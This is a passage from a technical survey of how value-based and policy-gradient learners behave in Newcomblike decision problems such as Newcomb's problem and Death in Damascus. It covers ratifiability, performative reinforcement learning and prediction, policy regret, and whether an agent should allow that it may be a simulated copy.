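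Discontinuous NDPs may have no ratifiable policy. Suppose that in Death in Damascus, Death goes to Damascus if you stay there with probability one half or more, and to Aleppo otherwise. Fleeing to Aleppo is strictly better in the first case, and staying is strictly better in the second. Every policy therefore gives positive probability to the worse action given where Death goes, so no policy is ratifiable.

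The result is weaker for a learner that stops exploring, because its estimates may be accurate only for the actions it keeps taking. Bell and colleagues show that the limit then need only be weakly ratifiable, meaning that all the actions the learner takes are equally good. Every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable, including always one-boxing. For example, a learner might try two-boxing only early on, while its policy is still mostly to two-box, and find the opaque box empty each time. If it then switches to one-boxing and never tries two-boxing again, it earns 10 a round indefinitely because its estimate for two-boxing is out of date.

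We can't count on such luck, because a learner can get stuck on a bad deterministic policy in the same way. In some problems, such luck doesn't help. The best policy in one example from the previous section takes the worse of two actions 49.5 per cent of the time, and this policy is not even weakly ratifiable.

### Learners that never settle

A learner may be unable to reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin. An ε-greedy learner always favours one city, and favours it more strongly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so it can't converge to that policy. By the theorem, it can't converge to any other policy while it keeps exploring. Instead, it keeps switching to whichever city currently looks better. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it earns 1.8 a round whichever city it favours, while tossing a fair coin earns 5.

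A softmax learner can maintain a mixed policy, because its action probabilities depend on small differences between its value estimates. For example, to go to Aleppo twice as often as to Damascus, its estimate for Aleppo must be higher by $\beta \ln 2$. This difference goes to zero as the temperature $\beta$ does, which is consistent with both cities being equally good in the limit.

Bell and colleagues tested this on the asymmetric version of the problem, where the agent gets a reward of 5 even if it meets Death in Aleppo. The only ratifiable policy, which is also optimal, goes to Aleppo with probability 2/3. They chose this version because in the symmetric one, a learner whose temperature is still high also mixes evenly, which can be mistaken for success. The temperature in round $n$ was $n^{-k}$, so a larger $k$ means faster cooling. They counted a run as converged if the estimated value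 of Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds. Aleppo is worth 6.67 under the ratifiable policy and 5 to an agent that always goes there.

The learner converged reliably if its temperature fell slowly enough. The experiments included 20,000 simulations for each value of $k$ that is a multiple of 0.025, and 510,000 for each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55. The extra runs were used to examine a kink that consistently appeared in the curve at $k = 0.5$. The random error in an average of $n$ rewards also shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, so the kink may occur because the temperature drops below the noise in the estimates when $k > 0.5$.

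For some problems, slow cooling isn't enough. Bell and colleagues constructed one, the Repellor Problem, to prove this. It has three actions, which we can picture in a circle, so that $a_1$ follows $a_3$. The expected reward of $a_i$ is

$$\pi(a_{i+1}) + 4 \cdot 13^3\, \pi(a_i) \prod_j \left(\pi(a_j) - \tfrac14\right),$$

where the second term applies only if every action has probability at least 1/4. The only ratifiable policy chooses evenly among the three.

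Near that policy, the second term is about $5.1\,\pi(a_i)$, so an action's reward rises as the policy takes it more often. If the learner takes $a_1$ slightly more often than the other actions, the reward for $a_1$ rises by about five times as much as the reward for $a_3$, which gains through the first term. The learner then takes $a_1$ even more often and moves further from the even mixture. Once any action's probability falls below 1/4, the second term disappears, leaving only the first, which always favours the action just before the most frequent one in the circle.

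By the theorem, a learner's policy almost surely does not converge if the learner explores infinitely often, uses the same learning rate for all actions, and becomes ever more sensitive to differences between its value estimates. A softmax learner whose temperature falls to zero meets the last condition. Bell and colleagues also require random rewards for which the estimates are never exactly equal.

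The Repellor Problem is artificial, but loss-averse rock-paper-scissors is a simple game that may have the same effect. The opponent draws its move from your policy. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Again, only the even mixture is ratifiable. In Bell and colleagues' experiments, neither the five softmax runs with temperature $1/\log t$ nor the five ε-greedy runs with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ appeared to settle. The ε-greedy learners switched from one move to another at longer and longer intervals, because their estimates were averages over the whole past and new results had to outweigh a longer history before each switch. Bell and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that slow-cooling softmax learners cannot converge in this game.

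Failing to converge can improve a learner's reward in this game. Both players use the same policy, so the agent wins as often as it loses, and its average reward is −9 times its chance of winning. The even mixture is the only policy that a value-based learner could settle on, but it has the highest chance of winning, one third, and therefore the lowest average reward, −3. An agent that always plays rock draws every round and earns 0, the best possible reward. A learner that doesn't converge but plays one move for long stretches also does much better than the even mixture.

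### Action frequencies

A policy that never settles can still take each action a stable fraction of the time. Bell and colleagues prove that these long-run frequencies must satisfy three conditions. Their result applies to problems with a single state and to learners whose policy is almost deterministic in each round, such as $\varepsilon$-greedy learners with shrinking $\varepsilon$.

The first condition is that every action with a positive long-run frequency must earn the same reward when the policy always takes that action. In Newcomb's problem, always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5, so the learner can't keep a positive long-run frequency on both. In the symmetric Death in Damascus, always staying and always fleeing both earn 0, so a stable split is possible.

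The second condition applies if the learner takes several actions with positive frequency. While it is mostly taking one of them, some other action must be at least as good, or the learner would never switch. Suppose an opponent samples from the learner's policy, and the learner scores 2 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Always choosing $a$ scores as much as always choosing $b$, so the first condition allows the learner to take both with positive frequency. But while the learner mostly chooses $a$, switching to $b$ would score almost nothing on average, so the second condition rules this out.

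The third condition concerns actions that the learner tries infinitely often but with a frequency that goes to zero. If the learner explores such an action mainly while following its usual policies, then either the action looks no better than the usual actions under at least one of those policies, or always taking it would earn less than the usual policies do.

The second possibility allows an ε-greedy learner in Newcomb's problem to one-box almost all the time. Suppose it uses plain averages, explores in one round out of 100, and starts by favouring one-boxing. The opaque box is nearly always full, so the average for one-boxing is about 9.9. When the learner explores by two-boxing, it gets 15 and starts to favour two-boxing. The predictor detects this and leaves the opaque box empty, so the learner gets 5. After a round or two, the average for two-boxing drops below 9.9 and the learner goes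 back to one-boxing.

Each experiment that yields 15 leads to about one deliberate two-boxing round that yields 5, and the two average 10. The learner two-boxes in about 2 per cent of rounds and averages a reward of about 9.9. As exploration declines, the frequency of one-boxing approaches 1. This is consistent with the main theorem, because the policy keeps switching and never converges. If the same learner instead starts by favouring two-boxing, it finds the box empty almost every time, gets nothing when it tries one-boxing, and stays with two-boxing.

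The softmax learner in the table above could not escape this way because its policy changed gradually, so it tried both actions under nearly the same prediction. The ε-greedy learner jumps between two very different policies, and most of its one-boxing happens while the prediction is one-boxing, so its averages reflect some of the policy's effect on the box.

Bell and colleagues believe, again based on experimental evidence, that the frequencies themselves do not converge for an ε-greedy learner in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. They leave open whether their three conditions extend to problems with more than one state.

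### Retraining after each deployment

Companies often train a policy, deploy it, collect new data and train again. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) analyses this procedure for environments with many states. It defines a policy as performatively stable if the policy is optimal in the environment that results from deploying it. With a single state, this is the same as being ratifiable. With several states, a policy that is ratifiable in all of them is stable, but a stable policy may choose badly in states it never reaches.

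Stable policies need not be optimal here either. In an example from Mandal and colleagues, action $a$ gives a reward of $\tfrac12 - e\theta$ and action $b$ gives $\tfrac12 + e\theta$, where $\theta$ is the probability of choosing $a$ and $e$ is a small positive number. Always choosing $b$ is stable and yields $\tfrac12$ per round, but choosing $a$ with probability $\tfrac14$ yields $\tfrac12 + e/8$ on average.

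Simple retraining may go round in circles. In Death in Damascus, a policy of staying leads to data in which fleeing is better, the next policy flees, and the one after that stays. Mandal and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty, $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared discounted frequencies with which the policy visits each state and takes each action. This favours mixtures and prevents large jumps. For a single round of Death in Damascus, if $p_t$ is the current probability of staying, the next one is

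$$p_{t+1} = \tfrac12 - \frac{10}{\lambda}\left(p_t - \tfrac12\right),$$

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 20$, each retraining halves the distance from a fair coin, so a start at 0.9 leads to 0.3, then 0.6, then 0.45. With $\lambda$ below 10 the distance grows until the policy jumps between extremes.

Their general theorem has the same form. If transitions and rewards change smoothly enough with the policy, and $\lambda$ is large enough compared with that sensitivity, retraining converges to a stable solution of the penalised problem. The penalty also shifts that solution. In Newcomb's problem with $\lambda = 20$, retraining converges to a policy that one-boxes with probability 0.375. The result approaches the exact ratifiable policy, which always two-boxes, only as the penalty becomes small.

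*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) relaxes the assumptions by covering environments that adjust slowly, so the current environment depends on the previous one as well as on the policy. This is closer to how the users of a recommendation system or a chatbot adapt. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* points out that the repeated-retraining methods in this line of work are all designed to find stable policies, which are generally suboptimal.

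*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* drops the smoothness assumption and considers mixtures of policies. The learner draws one policy at the start of each episode, and the environment responds to that policy. A mixture is stable if no single policy would do better on average against the responses to the policies drawn. In the version of Death in Damascus with no ratifiable policy, a learner that alternates between staying with probability 0.51 and 0.49 earns 4.9 on average. Always staying would earn 5 against the same responses, so the mixture is within 0.1 of being stable. Probabilities closer to one half reduce the gap.

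The paper distinguishes two kinds of stability for environments with several states. Local stability weighs each state by how often the deployed policies visit it. The paper gives an algorithm that achieves local stability in any environment, however abruptly the environment responds, with a gap that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ deployments. Global stability also counts the states that an alternative policy would reach. In one of the paper's examples, no mixture comes close to global stability. Guaranteeing approximate global stability requires a limit on how much the transition probabilities can vary between policies.

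A stable mixture must two-box because, against any fixed set of predictions, always two-boxing earns 5 more than the mixture for every round in which the mixture one-boxes.

### Why other learners one-box

Several researchers have nevertheless found that learning or selection leads to one-boxing. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, even used two ordinary ε-greedy value learners, one with SARSA and one with plain averages. In their story, an underwater robot must decide whether to repair a leaking oil well. If we add 4,000 to each payoff and then divide by 200, the payoffs are 10 or 0 for repairing and 15 or 5 for not repairing, as in the version of Newcomb's problem used here.

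Each learner ran for 10,000 steps at different levels of prediction accuracy, and the results were averaged over 50 runs. At high accuracy the learners chose to repair, which corresponds to one-boxing. At low accuracy they chose not to repair, and at an accuracy of around 0.75 they chose at random.

In Meyer and colleagues' formulas, the varying number is the probability $c$ that the prediction matches the robot's action. They describe it as the probability that the other party cooperates, but if that were independent of the robot's action, not repairing would always be better by 5. Under the formulas, one-boxing is worth $10c$ and two-boxing $15 - 10c$. The two are equal at $c = 0.75$, so choosing at random there doesn't lower the expected reward. Because the prediction depends on the action, the problem is an ordinary bandit, and a value learner solves it. If the predictor is equally accurate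 but its prediction depends only on the policy, two-boxing keeps its advantage of 5 and a learner that converges will two-box.

Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, derive one-boxing from evolutionary selection instead. In their model, predictors meet players at random and can see each player's type. One type takes its own predictability into account and one-boxes, while the other ignores it and two-boxes. Evolution favours the one-boxing type because it earns more, 10 against 5 with the payoffs used here. Selection never compares the two actions within one type.

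Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, shows that an agent that repeats whatever has been followed by high rewards in similar problems ends up following evidential decision theory. That theory's recommendation in Newcomb's problem depends on what the agent counts as its choice. Bell and colleagues explain that the learner in work like Oesterheld's usually assigns values to whatever it chooses, which may be a whole policy, whereas their learners choose policies but assign values to actions. Always one-boxing has the better record of rewards if an agent compares whole policies, but two-boxing has the better record if it compares actions while its policy barely changes.

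Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe a learner that one-boxes without assigning any value to actions it didn't take. It considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and promises a reward. The hypotheses bid for control in an auction. The winner pays the reward it promised out of its wealth and receives the actual reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so that the learner keeps testing all of them.

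Suppose the predictor always foresees the learner's actual choice. A hypothesis that recommends one-boxing and promises a reward of 10 breaks even whenever it wins. One that recommends two-boxing and promises 15 pays 15, receives 5, and soon runs out of wealth. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an option guarantees some reward whenever the learner takes it, and the learner can efficiently identify that option, then the learner's long-run average reward is at least that amount. The learner therefore earns 10 a round on average. One-boxing guarantees 10 only because the predictor foresees the choice itself and not just its probability.

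They also reject low regret, a common standard for learning algorithms. Regret is how much more the agent would have earned with other actions. In Newcomb's problem, if we hold the contents of the boxes fixed, a one-boxer has a regret of 5 in every round and a two-boxer has none, although the one-boxer earns twice as much.

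## Which learning methods can find the best policy?

Ordinary value learners can converge only to ratifiable policies, because they compare actions with the prediction held fixed. To find the best policy, a method also has to measure how the prediction changes with the policy.

We can keep these two effects apart by giving the value of a policy two arguments. Let $p$ be the agent's probability of one-boxing and $p'$ the probability of one-boxing in the policy that the predictor read. With 10 or nothing in the opaque box and 5 in the transparent one, the average reward is

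$$V(p, p') = 10p' + 5(1-p).$$

The predictor reads the policy that the agent follows, so $p' = p$ and the value is $5 + 5p$. If $p$ rises a little, the value changes at the rate

$$\frac{dV}{dp} = \frac{\partial V}{\partial p} + \frac{\partial V}{\partial p'} = -5 + 10 = 5.$$

The action part is −5 because the agent leaves the transparent box behind more often, and the response part is +10 because the opaque box is full more often.

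Policy-gradient methods improve a policy in small steps, each in the direction that seems to raise its value. The usual estimator of that direction multiplies each reward by the gradient of the log-probability of the action just taken, and averages the results. Suppose the policy has a single parameter $\theta$, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The gradient of the log-probability is then $1-p$ for one-boxing and $-p$ for two-boxing. At $p = 0.5$, one-boxing earns 5 on average and two-boxing earns 10, so the estimate is

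$$0.5 \times 5 \times 0.5 \;-\; 0.5 \times 10 \times 0.5 = -1.25,$$

and the learner lowers $p$. The true slope at this point is +1.25. The same thing happens at every $p$: the estimate has the right size and the wrong sign, because it contains only the action part, −5, while the two parts together come to +5.

In an MDP, the reward doesn't depend on $\theta$ once we know the action, so there is no response part to leave out and the estimator is correct. Bell and colleagues did not analyse policy-gradient methods, but these include A2C and PPO, two of the algorithms that lost points in Tempting Button. In that environment, pushing gains 2 points on the one turn in four that has a button, so the action part is +0.5 per turn. The estimator leaves out the response part, which is −1.5.

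Omitting the response part doesn't always do harm. In Death in Damascus, where $p$ is the probability of staying, the action part and the response part both equal $10 - 20p$. The usual estimate therefore has the right sign and half the right size, and following it leads to the best policy, $p = 1/2$.

### Measuring the response

Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, derived the full gradient for problems with many states. Write $A(s,a)$ for the advantage of an action, meaning how much more it is worth in state $s$ than the policy's average there. The gradient is the expected value of

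$$\sum_t \gamma^t \Big[ A(s_t,a_t)\big(\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \nabla \log P_\pi(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)\big) + \nabla r_\pi(s_t,a_t) \Big],$$

where $P_\pi$ and $r_\pi$ are the transition probabilities and rewards when the environment responds to $\pi$. The term with $\log \pi$ is the usual estimator. The other two terms describe how the transitions and the rewards shift with the policy.

In Newcomb's problem, only the reward shifts, by 10 per unit of $p$. A learner has to know that rate to use the formula, so it needs a differentiable model of the predictor. It can't learn such a model from rewards earned under a single fixed policy, because those rewards don't show what the predictor would have done with a different policy.

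The algorithm's guarantee is weak. For one family of environments, with rewards between $-R$ and $R$, Basu and colleagues prove that the algorithm gets within $R/(1-\gamma)$ of the best return, plus an error that shrinks with training. But no policy could earn more than $R/(1-\gamma)$. In Newcomb's problem, $R/(1-\gamma)$ would be 15, and always two-boxing is only 5 worse than the best policy, so a bound of that size wouldn't rule out two-boxing. Their experiment is more encouraging. In a gridworld, a small map that the agent crosses square by square, the algorithm reached an average return of about 18 after 1,000 iterations, while the retraining method of Mandal and colleagues stayed near 0.

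A learner doesn't need a model if it deploys slightly different policies and compares their returns. The algorithm in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* picks a random direction, deploys one policy a small step along it and another a small step the opposite way, and divides the difference in their returns by the distance between them. Each trial policy runs in the environment that responds to it, so the difference includes both parts of the gradient. In Newcomb's problem, with a starting point of $p = 0.5$ and steps of 0.1, the trial policies have average returns of 8 and 7, so the gradient estimate is $(8-7)/0.2 = 5$.

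But single rewards range from 0 to 15, so the learner has to average over many rounds to detect a difference of 1. It needs about 240 rounds with each policy to reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.5. The paper proves that the number of policy evaluations needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best value grows roughly like $\varepsilon^{-4}$, so halving the error takes about sixteen times as many evaluations. This result is the first polynomial-time guarantee for reaching the best policy in this setting.

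The proof requires that the environment responds smoothly and that every policy visits every state often enough. It also requires an entropy bonus, an extra reward for randomising, that is large compared with the environment's response. Without the bonus, a learner can settle on a worse policy. For example, suppose an agent plays against an opponent who samples from the agent's policy, and each gets 2 if both choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$, and 0 otherwise. If $p$ is the probability of $a$, the value is $2p^2 + (1-p)^2$, with slope $6p - 2$. A learner that starts below $p = 1/3$ and follows the full gradient, including the opponent's response, converges to always choosing $b$ and earns 1 instead of 2.

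With a bonus of 1.5 times the policy's entropy, the objective in this game has only one peak, so the starting point no longer matters. But the peak is at $p \approx 0.91$, where the policy earns 1.66. In Newcomb's problem, an entropy bonus with weight $\lambda$ also moves the optimum, to one-boxing with probability $1/(1+e^{-5/\lambda})$, which is 0.73 at $\lambda = 5$ and 0.993 at $\lambda = 1$. A softmax value learner at temperature 5 instead two-boxes with probability 0.73.

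A learner can also compare whole policies instead of adjusting one in small steps. It could play one round with a policy of always one-boxing and earn 10, play another with a policy of always two-boxing and earn 5, and then keep the first policy. Albert and Heiner's evolutionary model compares whole policies in this way. But with 20 states and two actions there are over a million deterministic policies to compare, and in problems like Death in Damascus the best policy is randomized, so it isn't among them.

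Any such comparison requires the environment to respond to each policy while it is being tried. The carmakers' test that chose a driving style at random each morning measured only the action part, because other drivers didn't know which policy was in use.

### Values that take the policy as an input

Trial deployments take a lot of resources, and the methods above use each result for a single step and then discard it. *Policy Evaluation Networks* (Harb, Schaul and colleagues, 2020) proposed storing the results and using them to train a neural network that predicts a policy's return from a description of the policy. The network can then predict the return of untried policies, and the learner follows the gradient of that prediction with respect to the policy's parameters.

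For Newcomb's problem, the network would receive $p$ and learn to output $5 + 5p$. The slope is +5 because the returns in the training data already include the predictor's response to each policy. Bell and colleagues say that this approach in principle avoids the failures of value learners, but that its practicality remains to be seen.

Some versions also keep the action as an input and learn $Q(a, p)$, which is $10p$ for one-boxing and $5 + 10p$ for two-boxing. Such a learner still fails if it holds $p$ fixed and picks the action with the higher value. It has to differentiate the policy's average value, $p\,Q(\text{one-box}, p) + (1-p)\,Q(\text{two-box}, p)$, with respect to $p$ both in the action probabilities and inside $Q$.

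The main difficulty is how to describe a policy to the value network. A policy may be a neural network with millions of parameters, and two networks with very different parameters can behave identically. Harb and colleagues run the policy on a set of probing states and give the value network the resulting actions as a fingerprint of the policy. *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2022) trains the probing states along with the rest of the value network, so that training finds a few states where a policy's actions reveal most about its return. The learner then improves the policy by changing its actions in those states.

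A fingerprint resembles an environment that simulates the agent, since both run the policy on chosen inputs. If the reward depends on the policy's output for an input that the fingerprint leaves out, the network can't learn how that output affects the reward. Alexander and colleagues' two agents act alike in every history that can arise, but one earns 1 and the other earns 0. They would have the same fingerprint unless its inputs included the made-up history on which they differ.

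*Value function estimation using conditional diffusion models for control* (2023) calls conditioning on the policy a hard, unsolved task. One way it tries to describe a policy is by the number of training steps that produced it. This description is compact, but it covers only policies on the learner's own training path, and a learner that is drifting towards two-boxing needs information about policies closer to one-boxing.

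*Massively Scaling Explicit Policy-conditioned Value Functions* (2025) returns to using the parameters themselves as input, and trains on a large store of policies and their returns. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) notes that the original experiments used fairly small policy networks on simple control problems, and tries to bring the idea into mainstream methods. Researchers developed these policy-conditioned value networks for ordinary environments, where the response part is zero and standard estimators already work.

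### Committing as a leader

If the environment responds to the policy because it contains another agent that does, we can try to model that agent. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and chooses the best response. Bell and colleagues suggest that a maker of self-driving cars is like a leader and the human drivers are like followers.

Assuming that the predictor best-responds to the agent's policy changes the solution to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor scores a point for each correct forecast. If the agent one-boxes with probability $p > 1/2$, the predictor's best response is always to forecast one-boxing, so the opaque box is always full. The agent then earns $10 + 5(1-p)$ on average, which increases as $p$ falls towards one half. If the predictor resolves ties in the agent's favour, the agent does best by committing to one-box exactly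 half the time, which earns 12.5. Against a predictor that samples its forecast from the policy, the same commitment earns 7.5, less than the 10 from always one-boxing.

A leader that doesn't know how the follower responds can learn it from experience. Let $f(p)$ be the probability that the opaque box is full when the agent one-boxes with probability $p$. The agent can always tell from its reward whether the box was full, so it can estimate $f$ by trying several policies and then maximise $10f(p) + 5(1-p)$. It should include policies between $p = 0$ and $p = 1$, because the sampling predictor and the best-responding one both leave the box empty at $p = 0$ and fill it at $p = 1$. An agent that draws a straight line between those two points misses the 12.5 it could get with the best-responding predictor.

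With several states, the calculation can be intractable even for a leader that knows the game. Mandal and colleagues cite a proof that computing the best commitment is NP-hard in stochastic games, where two players' actions move them between states. Bell and colleagues have a different reservation, which is that most people don't reason rationally about rare disasters such as car crashes and use a simplified picture of how a car behaves. A Newcomblike decision process can represent such drivers because it allows any response to the policy.

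### Stable and optimal

Research on deployed prediction systems starts from the same distinction between the action part and the response part. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

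Suppose that deploying a model with parameters $\theta$ produces data with distribution $D(\theta)$. The model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower average error when each is measured on the data from its own deployment. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average error on the data from this model's deployment. Retraining a stable model on that data gives the same model back.

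Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature $X$ is +1 or −1, and the model forecasts heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta X$. The true probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, so it moves towards the forecast. If $\mu = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, retraining sets the next $\theta$ to $0.2 + 0.25\theta$. This converges to a stable model with $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon) = 0.267$, whose forecasts are exactly right. The model with the lowest squared error has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon) = 0.4$. When $X = 1$, it forecasts heads with probability 0.9 although the true probability is 0.8. It is overconfident, but its forecasts move the coin further from 50:50, which makes the coin easier to predict. Its average squared error is 0.170, against 0.179 for the stable model.

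Retraining converges if the response is weak enough. Perdomo and colleagues measure the strength of the response by a sensitivity $\varepsilon$, which means that a change of size $d$ in the parameters shifts the data distribution by at most $\varepsilon d$. Let $b$ be a bound on how fast the slope of the error function can change, and let $c$ be the function's least curvature. If $\varepsilon b/c < 1$, retraining approaches a unique stable model at a geometric rate.

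*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that when the ratio is just above that threshold of 1, computing even an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem for which nobody expects an efficient algorithm. If the response is discontinuous, there may be no stable model. Suppose a model forecasts a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if $\theta$ is above one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, although the optimal forecast is exactly one half.

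Randomising over models removes these obstacles. Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that if a learning algorithm has low regret compared with every fixed model, choosing at random among the models it produced gives an approximately stable mixture, however the data respond. Low regret leads to stability because both are defined by comparing models with the data held fixed. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) adds that under the older, stricter conditions, such a mixture can be turned into a single stable model.

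In reinforcement learning, the data are the transitions and rewards. Using the two-argument value from the start of this section, an optimal policy maximises $V(\pi, \pi)$, while a policy $\pi$ is stable if no $\pi^*$ makes $V(\pi^*, \pi)$ larger than $V(\pi, \pi)$. Stability therefore requires only that changing the action part alone cannot increase the value. In Newcomb's problem, the only stable policy is the ratifiable one, always two-boxing.

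A stable policy can also be optimal. If the opaque box held 4 instead of 10, the parts would be −5 and +4, and always two-boxing would be both stable and optimal. For prediction problems, Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together if the error function is curved enough and neither it nor the data distribution changes too abruptly. The reward in Newcomb's problem is linear in $p$, so it lacks this curvature, and with 10 in the opaque box the stable and optimal policies are at opposite ends of the range.

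The penalty that Mandal and colleagues use, with weight $\lambda$, supplies the missing curvature. Their theorem guarantees that retraining converges if

$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}(2\varepsilon_r + 5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4},$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ are the sensitivities of the rewards and the transitions. With ten states, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon_r = 0.01$ and fixed transitions, $\lambda$ has to exceed about 76,000. If each reward is at most 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so a penalty of that weight swamps it. The condition is sufficient and not necessary, and in a single round of Death in Damascus a weight just above 10 is enough.

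Later work extends the search for stable policies to several learners at once. Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, prove that if the environment isn't too sensitive to the learners' policies, such games have an equilibrium in which no learner gains by changing its policy while the environment's response stays fixed. Learners that each follow their own policy gradient get close to such an equilibrium. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* shows that its guarantee of local stability for mixtures also holds for several independent learners.

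### Policy regret

Regret has the same defect as stability when the environment reacts to the learner. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that ordinary regret compares the learner's results with what other actions would have earned if the opponent had still reacted to the original ones. No learner can get those results, because the opponent would react to the new actions instead. A learner can even achieve low regret by provoking the opponent into making every action equally bad.

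They instead propose policy regret, which is the difference between what the learner lost and what it would have lost if it had played another sequence of actions from the start, with the opponent reacting to that sequence. Suppose the predictor in a repeated Newcomb's problem fills the opaque box whenever the agent one-boxed in the previous round. An agent that always two-boxes earns 5 a round. Its ordinary regret is zero, but its policy regret is 5 a round, because always one-boxing would have earned 10. An agent that always one-boxes has an ordinary regret of 5 a round and a policy regret of zero.

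No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that remembers all of the learner's past actions. The opponent picks an action that the learner has a positive chance of taking in the first round. If the learner takes it, the opponent inflicts the maximum loss in every later round, whatever the learner does. The learner has no information beforehand about which action to avoid.

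If the opponent remembers only the last $m$ rounds, the learner can solve this problem by dividing time into batches longer than $m$, playing a single action throughout each batch, and giving its ordinary learning algorithm only the average reward. With batches of 100 rounds and the predictor described above, a one-boxing batch averages 10, or 9.9 if it follows a two-boxing batch. A two-boxing batch averages 5, or 5.1 if it follows a one-boxing batch. An ordinary bandit algorithm that receives these averages learns to one-box.

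The remedy slows learning. For a learner with a fixed list of actions, total policy regret after $T$ rounds grows like $T^{2/3}$, while ordinary regret grows like $T^{1/2}$. Halving the average shortfall per round therefore takes eight times as many rounds, rather than four times as many. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir) shows that in a setting where losses may drift, the $T^{2/3}$ rate is the best possible even if the opponent reacts to the learner only by adding a loss when it switches actions.

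Batches also work against a predictor that reads the agent's current policy, because the agent's action is already fixed from the second round of each batch onward. But Arora and colleagues guarantee only that the learner does about as well as the best constant action. In Death in Damascus every constant action earns 0, so a learner can have no policy regret by this measure and still miss the 5 that tossing a fair coin earns. For the guarantee to cover the coin, the list of options would have to include tossing it afresh in each round.

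### Do people respond to known policies?

These methods are worth the effort only if the response part is large in practice. The usual examples are self-driving cars and recommendation systems, but there is little evidence that it is large in either.

Bell and colleagues write that there are real-world reports of people bullying timid autonomous cars. They cite a 2016 article in *MIT Technology Review* and a 2020 paper in a journal on accident prevention, but give no figures for how often this happens or how much it delays the cars. Even a count of such incidents would not show whether people are responding to the car's policy. A driver who cuts in on a car that is visibly leaving a large gap may be reacting to the gap, as he would with a timid human driver, and an ordinary MDP can represent that. To isolate a response to the policy, researchers would have to compare how people treat two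 cars making the same manoeuvre when they know that only one of them always yields.

The recommendation-system example of a viewer who skips a cat video is illustrative and has no data behind it. Mandal and colleagues cite studies from 2018 and 2020 for the claim that recommendation systems change both who uses a platform and how people use it. This supports the general idea that deployment changes the environment, but it doesn't show that users work out the policy and act to influence it. People may simply change their habits in response to what the system shows them.

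The clearest measurement comes from Wisconsin, where public schools give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo describe data showing that the probability of graduating jumps at the cutoff. Here the outcome does depend on the deployed model, but the schools respond to its predictions by following a rule, and the pupils needn't know about it.

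Researchers test the learning algorithms on responses they wrote themselves. Perdomo and colleagues start from a real data set and simulate how people would change their features to get a better score. In the gridworld of Mandal and colleagues, a second agent reacts to the learner according to a smooth function chosen in advance. Basu and colleagues write that this gridworld is the only benchmark for performative reinforcement learning.

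## Should the agent allow that it may be the simulated copy?

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts the agent's choice by running a copy of the agent and offering it the same two boxes. Each round then calls the agent twice, once inside the predictor's simulation and once for real. The agent gets the same observation both times, so it can't tell which call it is in.

In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson (2005) argues that not knowing whether you are the simulated copy gives you a reason to one-box, even if you don't believe that a choice can affect the past. If you are the copy, your choice causes the opaque box to be full or empty, whereas if you are the real agent, it only determines whether you also take the transparent box.

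With 10 or nothing in the opaque box and 5 in the transparent one, one-boxing in the simulated call adds 10 to the real agent's reward, and one-boxing in the real call costs 5. If the agent thinks the two calls are equally likely, one-boxing is better by

$$0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 5 = 2.5.$$

It is better as long as the probability of being the copy is above one third. With Nozick's payoffs of a million and a thousand, a probability above 1 in 1,001 is enough.

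If the agent one-boxes with probability $p$ in every call, the value of the policy is still $5 + 5p$. The simulated call adds 10 to the slope and the real call subtracts 5. These are, respectively, the response part and the action part of the gradient in the previous section.

The verdict of causal decision theory depends on whether the agent allows that it may be the simulated copy. Bell and colleagues' action values count only the real call, which makes always two-boxing the only ratifiable policy. If the agent also counts the simulated call, the only ratifiable policy is to always one-box.

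### How likely is it that this call is the simulation?

One half seems natural if the predictor runs one copy every time. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time because it simulates the agent in only half the rounds. In the other half it fills the box at random. There are two well-known ways to assign probabilities here:

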